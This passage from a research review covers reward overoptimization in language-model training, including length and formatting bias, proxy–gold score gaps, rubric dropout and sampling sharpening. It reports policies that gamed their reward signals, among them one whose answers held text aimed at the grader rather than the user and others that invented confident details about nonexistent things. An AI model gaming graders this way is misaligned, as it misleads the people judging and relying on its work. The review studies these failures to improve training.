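where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average for its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They multiply because a subtracted penalty lets the policy raise its reward by writing less, whatever happens to quality. They scored the results on Arena-Hard, without any length correction, and on AlpacaEval with the length-controlled win rate. Lengths in tokens are in parentheses.

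| Model | Arena-Hard, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| After ordinary GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| After length-rescaled GRPO | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, start | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| After ordinary GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| After length-rescaled GRPO | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

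The smaller model's ordinary run gained 19 points on one benchmark and lost 6 on the other. The length correction probably explains much of the difference, but the benchmarks also use different prompts. The rescaled runs are better evidence, because the 8B model gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard while its answers grew by 7 tokens. Almost none of that gain can come from length, and the 1,172 tokens that ordinary training added per answer brought no measurable benefit.

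Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found that the way a developer discourages length affects how much quality the model keeps. GRPO-style training compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so changing some rewards shifts that average and can turn a good answer's advantage negative. When they applied Li and colleagues' rescaling ($\alpha = 0.3$) to stored batches of answers, it reversed the sign of 11.7 percent of advantages on average across three sources of graded rewards. A drop in quality under a length penalty is therefore weak evidence that the quality came from length, because the penalty may have corrupted the training signal. This also applies to the failed penalties in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

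Weng and colleagues' method computes advantages from quality scores alone, then adds a bonus to answers that are above average in quality and shorter than the other above-average ones. The bonus is larger when those answers have similar scores, and it never changes the sign of an advantage. With answers about 30 percent shorter than those from ordinary training, the method kept 102.0 percent of the quality gain on Qwen3-4B and 98.4 percent on GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model. Two other methods kept between 68 and 76 percent at similar lengths. One was the rescaling from Li and colleagues, at more than 200 times the strength they had used for chat. When Weng and colleagues replaced the reward model with a rubric-based judge or an AI judge giving overall scores, their method still kept 99.4 percent of the gain on Qwen3-4B.

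In both models, the shortened answers had about a quarter fewer tokens than the answers from before training, so total token count can't explain the gain. But these counts include hidden reasoning, so the visible answers may have grown while the reasoning shrank.

The gain itself is also somewhat suspect. It is an average over three benchmarks, two of them judged by GPT-4.1. The third, IFBench, tests whether a model follows verifiable instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash's IFBench score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after ordinary training, before any length control, while its two GPT-4.1 scores each rose by more than 30 points. GPT-4.1 may have been rewarding real improvements that IFBench doesn't test, or it may favor some of the same features as the reward model, apart from length.

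## Training runs against a learned reward model, scored by a stronger one

Having human raters score many checkpoints is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. Later studies have used the same design.

### Where the gold score peaks

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization," Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold judge, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human preferences. They had a policy write pairs of answers, labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Because the gold judge defines quality in this experiment, any disagreement with it counts as the proxy's error. The design can't detect mistakes that the gold judge learned from people, such as a preference for answers that only look good.

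They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, these curves fit the results:

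$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The gold gain peaks at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. At distance $xd^*$, the gold gain as a share of its peak is $x(2-x)$ for best-of-n and $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning, because the constants cancel.

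| Distance from the starting policy, as a multiple of $d^*$ | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% of peak | 85% of peak |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

Both curves are nearly flat at the top, so a reinforcement learning run that ends 20 percent past its peak has lost only 2 percent of its gain and would appear to have plateaued.

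Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. KL distances also aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning began with a larger proxy–gold gap than best-of-n but later reached a higher gold score.

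The gold score peaked later with better proxies. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so policies could move further before quality declined. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

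These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to one riddle, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the sponge answer.

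Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak gold gain depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fit almost equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fit much worse. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and simulated KL-penalized training by reweighting a fixed set of answers, so they trained no policies.

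Their theory, which treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, also predicts a plateau. Under these assumptions, optimizing against a proxy that made ideal use of its comparisons would never lower quality. The gold gain would rise with the square root of the KL divergence until the divergence reached about $\log M$, then level off because the data could not identify any better answers. A fall in gold score therefore suggests that the proxy has extrapolated beyond what its data support, for example by scoring 800 tokens above 400 because 200 were better than 100.

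### Four policy–proxy pairings, scored every 10 steps

Unlike the work above, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues, examines which features a policy exploits. In economics, rent-seeking means obtaining income without producing anything of matching value. Wang and colleagues use "rent" for the proxy–gold gap, the part of the proxy score that the gold score doesn't support.

Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. They trained each policy against two proxies, one built on the same Qwen model and one on the same Llama model, with three random seeds per pairing, for 12 runs in total. Both proxies learned from the same pool of preference pairs labeled by the gold judge. With equal amounts of data, the Qwen proxy agreed with the gold judge on 86.6 percent of held-out pairs and the Llama proxy on 79.7 percent. They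 therefore gave the Qwen proxy less data, until both had an accuracy of 79.8 percent. Any difference in what the policies learned then probably comes from what each proxy favors, not from how often it is right.

The gold score is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Judges from unrelated families agreed with it on about 85 to 87 percent of pairs. The gold score does not generally favor longer answers, since the shorter answer won 55.6 percent of the preference pairs. Wang and colleagues scaled each judge's scores so that the SFT models' answers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every 10 steps during the 600-step runs, the policy answered the same 500 held-out prompts, and the proxy and gold models scored the answers.

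Their summary measure is the capture index described earlier, which is 1 minus the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain. They calculate it only when the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the ratio is unstable for small gains. In the worked length example, the index is 0.67 at 300 tokens, the best length, and 1 at 500 tokens, where quality has returned to its starting value. An index of 0.67 over a whole run can therefore occur even when every added token improved the answer.

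| Policy | Proxy | Capture index at step 600 | Average length, step 0 to step 600 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 224 → 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 218 → 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 224 → 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 218 → 553 |

Between 34 and 59 percent of the proxy gain was therefore real. The proportion changed during training. In the first run of the Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. That run's gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, with no statistically significant decline. Almost all of the proxy gain after the peak widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Early in training, the Qwen policy's gold score rose faster than its score from the Llama proxy, which gave a capture index of −0.14 at a KL divergence of 4 nats.

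The index didn't always rise with answer length. The pairing whose answers grew most had nearly the lowest index, and the one whose answers grew least had nearly the highest. The amount of proxy training data mattered more in a separate best-of-64 test, where the average index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 pairs to 0.17 with 80,000.

### Length during the runs

Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of length by comparing the three seeds of each pairing, whose policies wrote answers of different lengths to the same prompt at the same step. Within each group of three answers, they measured how the proxy and gold scores varied with the logarithm of length. This holds the prompt fixed, as a feature–quality slope requires. They then multiplied the difference between the two slopes by the growth in log length over the run, and divided the result by the growth in the proxy–gold gap.

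| Policy | Proxy | Proxy slope | Gold slope | Share of the gap's growth associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | +0.17 | +0.06 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | Llama | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
| Llama | Qwen | +0.11 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Llama | Llama | +0.14 | −0.07 | 0.22 |

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the length of a Qwen policy's answer is associated with a proxy score about 0.1 standard deviations higher and a gold score about 0.04 higher. For Llama policies, doubling the length is associated with a slightly smaller increase in proxy score and a gold score 0.03 to 0.05 lower. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the Qwen policies added detail while the Llama policies added padding, but nobody checked what the added text contained.

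By the definition in the first section, length had decoupled from quality for the Llama policies. Their gold scores still rose over the full run, so they must have improved in other ways. A rising gold curve is therefore weak evidence that every judge-favored feature is still useful.

The proxy and gold slopes were almost the same on the SFT models' answers, differing by only 0.004 for the Llama proxy. A developer who tested that proxy for length bias against the gold judge before training would have found almost none. The excess credit for length appeared only on answers that the trained policies wrote. One would expect this if training had changed the text that makes answers longer, or had taken length beyond the range where the two judges agreed.

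The estimate has two limitations. Seeds whose answers differ in length may also differ in other ways, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the length share overlaps with the effect of formatting. They also pooled all the checkpoints to get one slope per pairing, so the slopes can't show when the Llama policies' extra text began to lower quality.

### Formatting and closing summaries

To find what else the proxies overrated, Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of answers with almost equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. An AI judge described the differences, and clustering its descriptions produced candidates such as headings, bullet points, closing summaries, disclaimers and lists of external resources. The automatic rewrites described earlier then removed these features one at a time.

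Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the gap's growth when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, 8 percent when the Llama policy did, and at most 4 percent when either policy trained against the Llama proxy. The Llama proxy overrated resource lists instead, which accounted for about 5 percent. The two proxies therefore favored different features, even though they had the same accuracy and learned from the same pool of preference pairs.

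Formatting's share also changed during training. In the pairing where it ended at 35 percent, it was −20 percent at step 100. A negative share means that removing the formatting widened the gap, so at that point formatting was helping the gold score more than the proxy score. By step 600 it was helping the proxy score more. It may still have raised the gold score by a smaller amount, so this doesn't prove that formatting had decoupled from quality.

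In most pairings, the gold judge rewarded closing summaries more than the proxy did, even though they look like padding. The eight rewrites together explained 6 to 30 percent of the gap's growth, and the rewrites and length combined explained at most about half.

The policies in these runs are small, but larger public models show some of the same behavior. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints from three open model series, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The share of answers with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in a final stage that rewarded verifiable results.

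### Confident detail about things that don't exist

Specific detail usually makes an answer better, unless the detail is invented. To test this, Wang and colleagues asked questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer would be that the model can't verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. An AI judge labeled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

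| Model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen SFT model | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama SFT model | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

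The SFT models already invented details most of the time, so training against the Qwen proxy had little room to make this worse. It raised the rate from 83 to 97 percent in one case and from 95 to 100 percent in the other. The Qwen proxy had scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, while the gold judge scored them 0.80 to 1.12 lower.

Policies trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and instead explained how to look the answer up. This reduced the number of invented details, but the Llama policy's accuracy on ordinary factual questions also fell from 35 percent to 2 percent. The proxy's initial preferences don't fully predict this. On the Llama SFT model's answers, the Llama proxy had scored invented details about 0.56 above honest uncertainty, yet training still moved the policy away from them.

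The average gold score of these policies rose during the same training, so a gold curve based on 500 general prompts can hide a reversal on one type of question. It is unknown when the reversal began, because Wang and colleagues kept only the last checkpoint of each run and could not test earlier ones on the new questions.

Policies didn't exploit every weakness of the proxies. Both proxies gave answers about the same score whether or not they adopted a user's wrong suggestion, while the gold judge scored answers that adopted it 0.40 to 1.43 lower. Yet training hardly changed how often the policies followed such suggestions, since training against a proxy encourages a fault only if the fault raises the proxy's score.

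### Why the gold score leveled off instead of falling

Gao and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall, while Wang and colleagues saw mostly plateaus. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold score fell by 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training, but their method finds an average drop of about 0.02 even in simulated runs that have no drop. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues did not use in their main runs.

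The KL penalty has a coefficient of $\beta = 0.005$, so moving a policy one nat further from its SFT model is worthwhile only if it raises the proxy score by at least 0.005 standard deviations. The Qwen policies ended 112 to 119 nats from their SFT model, for a penalty of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, and the Llama policies ended 179 to 261 nats away.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without the penalty. In their unpenalized runs, the distance $d$ grew in proportion to the number of steps. At that constant rate, a run that peaked at step 370 would reach 1.6 times its peak distance by step 600 and lose about 16 percent of its gold gain. The Qwen policy had gained roughly 1.2 standard deviations against its own family's proxy, so it would lose about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the largest drop that Wang and colleagues observed. A policy slowed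 by the penalty might instead reach 1.2 times its peak distance, with a loss too small to notice. On this account, the plateau is the region around the peak, and the gold score would eventually fall.

There is little direct evidence for the penalty's role. When Wang and colleagues loosened the penalty to 0.001 in one exploratory run, the gold score fell by 0.067 from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in single runs at 0.01 and 0.05. This is consistent with a stronger penalty limiting the decline, but some runs at the standard setting of 0.005 lost more than the run at 0.001. The proxy score also kept rising after the gold score had leveled off, so the penalty hadn't stopped the policy from changing. The cap of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have limited the decline, particularly in the pairing whose answers averaged 847 tokens at the end.

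### A frozen reward and a refitted one

A reward model normally stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't learn from the answers the policy writes. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared a fixed reward with one they updated throughout training. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behavior. Here the examples were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the same answers.

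The reward comes from a simple classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to be one of the examples rather than the policy's own. It uses only eight properties of the answer: an AI judge's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and length. Because the classifier is so small, the researchers could read off its weights on length and length squared. These were positive for both audiences, so the reward tended to rise faster as answers got longer. At the start, a classifier of this kind could barely tell the SFT model's answers from the examples, so the large weights on length probably rested on small differences.

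With the classifier frozen, the average answer grew from 574 tokens in the first 50 steps to 1,480 in the last 50, although the examples averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the policy's answers above the real examples more than 90 percent of the time. In the other run, Wiliński and colleagues refitted the classifier after each new batch of answers, and length went from 553 to 648 tokens. Refitting limits this growth because once the policy's answers are longer than GPT-5.1's, length becomes a sign that the policy wrote them, and the classifier lowers their reward.

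Wiliński and colleagues measured quality with a judge that played no part in the reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each policy's answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 held-out prompts for each audience. It judged every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the researchers counted the pair as a tie, and they left ties out of the win rates.

| Policy | Win rate against the original Qwen model | Average length at the end of training (tokens) |
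|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before reinforcement learning | 79.0% | — |
| After training, frozen reward | 58.1% | 1,480 |
| After training, refitted reward | 85.8% | 648 |

The policy trained with the refitted reward beat the one trained with the frozen reward in 84.2 percent of direct comparisons. The frozen run looks like a reversal because it ended well below the SFT model it started from, although this comparison goes through a common opponent. In the earlier test of expanded answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick the longer version, so a length bias in the judge can't explain why it rated the 1,480-token answers so poorly.

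The evidence that length caused the drop is stronger here than in the rent-seeking runs, because Wiliński and colleagues also removed length from the classifier. With length removed, the frozen reward produced a win rate of 83.7 percent and the refitted one 84.6 percent. However, the effect depended on the starting model. When they started from the original Qwen model instead of the SFT model, answers didn't grow out of control under the frozen reward, and the refitted reward's advantage in a direct comparison was too small to be conclusive.

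These runs also had a KL penalty, but it didn't prevent the decline. Its weight was 0.01, twice the weight in the rent-seeking runs, but the rewards are on different scales, so the weights aren't comparable. A penalty that produces a plateau with one reward may be too weak for another that increases steeply with length.

Gao and colleagues had earlier derived a formula for the possible benefit of regularly updating the reward model. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an additional gold score of $\beta d \log k$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and they expected it to fail when the rounds become very short. Wiliński and colleagues' result agrees with the prediction that updates help, but they had Gemini judge only the final policies in this comparison,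 so it is unknown at what length the frozen run's answers began to get worse.

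## Training runs against an AI judge, scored by a stronger judge

When an AI judge replaces the reward model, gold scores can rise and fall in much the same way. Three studies from 2026 trained policies against cheap or small AI judges. Two measured quality with a stronger AI judge, and the third used math problems with known answers.

### A rubric judge on medical and science prompts

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts. The proxy judge, GPT-4o mini, graded each answer against a weighted rubric averaging nearly 30 criteria. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer.

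Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to prompts it had not trained on. The medical test used 1,000 hard prompts from HealthBench, with rubrics written by physicians. The science test used 368 prompts from ResearchQA, which also supplied the science training prompts, so only the medical test differed much from the training data.

In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had dropped to about 28 percent by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. The gold score fell much further in the science run, losing 21.5 points after peaking at 67.5 percent near step 200. A bias in the gold judge could explain these falls only if the bias changed with the policy's style.

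By the end of the science run, the answers were largely template scaffolding, such as repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every answer ran into the length limit while quality was falling. The study doesn't report length at each checkpoint, so it can't show at what length the answers stopped improving. Some of the drop in quality may also come from the limit cutting off the ends of answers.

At step 600, GPT-4o mini accepted 89.5 percent of the science criteria and the gold judge accepted 46.0 percent. GPT-4o mini rejected a criterion that the gold judge accepted in only 0.1 percent of cases, so almost all of its errors were wrong acceptances. Mahmoud and colleagues call this kind of error verifier failure, to distinguish it from gaps in the rubric.

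The 600 steps covered the training prompts about 1.3 times, and the gold score peaked about halfway through the first pass, so the policy can't have been learning tricks for individual prompts. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the generic criteria that recur across rubrics, which reward clear language or good organization. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary earns credit for organization on every prompt, regardless of the summary's content.

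### Dropping criteria at random

If stable generic criteria are the problem, varying which criteria count toward the reward should help. At each step, rubric dropout removes a new random share $f$ of a prompt's criteria before computing the reward, but always keeps at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

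The table gives gold scores in percent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

| Policy size | Prompts | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B | Medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
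| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the fall in scores but did not prevent it. In the largest science run, scores fell 16.4 points from their peak to step 600 with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Peak scores hardly changed, so a developer with access to a gold judge would have done better to stop the ordinary run at step 200 than to train with dropout until step 600.

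It isn't obvious why dropout should help at all, because on average it rewards the same things in the same proportions. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the amount by which an answer's verdict on it exceeds the group's average. The answer's lead over its group is the sum of $w_k\delta_k$ over the criteria that remain. If each criterion survives with probability $1-f$, then

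$$\text{mean lead} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

GRPO's standardization cancels the factor $1-f$, so only the noise remains. Suppose all weights are 1 and $f$ is 0.5. One answer leads its group by 1 on organization alone, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. Both have a mean lead of 0.5. The first answer's lead is either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is 0.5, compared with 0.16 for the second. Since noise slows learning, the policy should pick up the single-criterion shortcut more slowly than the broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

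Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. Rubrics often contain several criteria that cover nearly the same thing, and a shortcut survives if any one of them is kept. With three such criteria and 50 percent dropout, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit raises this to one in two, and it added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late gold score compared with ordinary dropout. The gains from dropout also came mostly on criteria that need specific content. In the 8B science run, 50 percent dropout raised the gold judge's pass rate at step 600 by 14 points on criteria about comparisons but only 4 points on criteria about examples.

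Dropout's advantage over ordinary training lasted when the 8B runs continued to two full passes through the data, which suggests that dropout did not merely delay the decline. In-domain reward from the proxy judge was about the same with and without dropout, so the policy was not learning less with it.

The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly every condition was run only once. The exception is the 4B policy on medical prompts with 50 percent dropout, which had late gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1 in its two runs. The first is 3 points above the run without dropout, and the second is level with it. Most of the medical gains in the table are smaller than the difference between these two runs, so they could be chance. The 7-point gain on science at 8B is harder to attribute to chance, as is the fall in the gold score, which appeared in all six runs without dropout.

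### Judges trained on a gold judge's labels

Besides using a rubric, another way to make a small judge stricter is to let it reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning prevents the gold score from falling. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 training examples on a scale of 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Non-reasoning judges output a score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, then were briefly trained with reinforcement learning.

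They trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters each against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At several checkpoints, the proxy and gold judges scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Under the non-reasoning judges, the proxy score rose to almost 9 for most policies, but the gold score eventually fell for every policy and every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score. Neither giving the 14B judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge, nor adding KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 prevented the fall. A KL penalty also failed to prevent a reversal in Wiliński and colleagues' frozen-reward run, although it may have prevented one in the rent-seeking runs.

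The gold score kept rising under the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that it had learned to exploit the judges. Its answers contained text aimed at the grader and often didn't do what the user had asked. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy did not help.

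The exploit also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judges, this 8B policy scored 89.6 percent, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. A rising gold score therefore does not always mean that quality is rising, even when a second AI judge also gives high scores, and a sudden late acceleration in the score is a good reason to read the answers.

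The proxy judges' accuracy before training did not predict which pattern would appear. Liu and colleagues scored each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Proxy judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
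| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | Rose throughout, through exploitation |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 89.3 | Rose throughout |

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning may have taught the proxy to make the same errors, so that both judges overrated the same text. That would explain why only judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning produced gold scores that never fell. Liu and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that supervising a judge's reasoning makes it a more effective training signal, and both explanations could be true.

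The study offers little evidence about length. Liu and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens and did not report their lengths. The judges were also instructed to mark down answers containing more than the user had asked for, which should have discouraged padding. The only clue comes from a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. Arena-Hard's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered this policy's creative-writing score from 99.2 to 90.8 percent, which suggests that its answers were longer or more heavily formatted than the baseline's. The same adjustment raised the first policy's score from 85.6 to 89.6 percent, so the two exploits evidently did not have length in common.

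### Early gains that come from sharper sampling

AI judges can share errors, so a task with a known answer gives a more reliable check on quality. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and Wang checked the results himself. The study paired two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with judges from several model families, for 12 pairings and 42 runs. The judge read a problem and a proposed solution but never the correct answer, and the reward was its calibrated confidence that the solution was right. To measure quality, a program extracted the final number from each solution and compared it with the answer key. In a manual check of 300 solutions that the program marked wrong and the judge accepted, 5.7 percent were correct.

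The solutions that the policies wrote during training became more accurate early on in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the 7B Qwen judge, for example, the 0.5B policy's accuracy rose from 23 to 47 percent by about step 130. A developer watching this curve would conclude that the proxy score had tracked quality for at least the first hundred steps.

On 200 held-out problems, however, no pairing gained more than 4 percentage points of accuracy on average at any checkpoint, and such a score typically varies by about 3.5 points by chance alone. Accuracy fell with the weaker judges, in one case from 33 percent to 2 percent.

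During training, the policy sampled each token at random according to its probabilities, but on the held-out problems it used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Training can raise sampled accuracy without changing greedy accuracy. For example, a policy might give the correct answer to a problem 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 percent of the time. Its most likely answer is already correct, so if training raises that answer's probability to 80 percent, sampled accuracy doubles even though the policy can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before. This effect is called sampling sharpening.

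To test for it, Wang took checkpoints from step 50 and measured both kinds of accuracy on the same held-out problems. The table shows changes from the SFT model in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Policy | Judge | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | +13 | +0.4 (−5 to +6) |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | +23 | +3.5 (−2 to +9) |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | +15 | +2.6 (−2 to +8) |

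A fourth pairing gave the same result. Most of the sampled gain came on problems that the policy already solved with greedy decoding. For the 1.5B policy, sampled accuracy on those problems rose from 49 to 79 percent. The intervals are wide enough to include a real gain of several points, and Wang checked only step 50, although sampled accuracy in one of the four pairings kept rising until about step 130. When he measured the SFT model's greedy accuracy again, it was 2 to 3 points lower for reasons he could not find, but this difference is small compared with the sampled gains.

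He then replaced the judge with the answer key, so only correct solutions earned a reward. By step 50, the early rise in sampled accuracy was again mostly sharpening. By step 150, the greedy accuracy of the 1.5B policy had risen by 5.4 points (1.3 to 9.6), while the 0.5B policy's gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Sampled accuracy can therefore rise early under either a perfect or a flawed reward, so an early rise doesn't show that the reward is good.

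The same problem affects the claim that a judge-favored feature first tracks quality and later stops. That claim often rests on the early part of a run, when answer length and gold scores rise together. If gold scores rise because the policy has stopped sampling its worse answers, the added length may have contributed nothing, in which case it never tracked quality. The math runs show that length curves can mislead. In 10 of the 11 pairings where Wang compared solution lengths, solutions grew from around 100 tokens to between 135 and 191. Yet the wrong solutions that the judge accepted were shorter on average than the wrong ones it rejected, so there was no sign that added length made the judge more likely to accept wrong solutions.

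Sharpening can still benefit users, because a randomly sampled answer is more likely to be good. But lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, gives the same benefit without any training.

We don't know whether sharpening explains the early gains in chatbot runs. Sharpening can concentrate probability on the one right answer to a math problem, but a question about a burn has many good answers. The policies in the other two studies were also larger. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared sampled answers with greedy ones, although the science policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its sampling is, was lower without dropout. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could have the gold judge score greedy answers at each checkpoint or measure the feature–quality slope among one checkpoint's answers to the same prompt.

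### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Wang's main question was what determines how quickly and how completely a policy learns to fool its judge. One account says that it depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy, and another that it depends on the judge alone. He measured the fooled fraction, which compares the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts now, $F$, with the share it accepted at the start, $F_0$:

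$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

A judge that accepted 16 percent of wrong solutions at the start and 47 percent late in training has a fooled fraction of 0.37.

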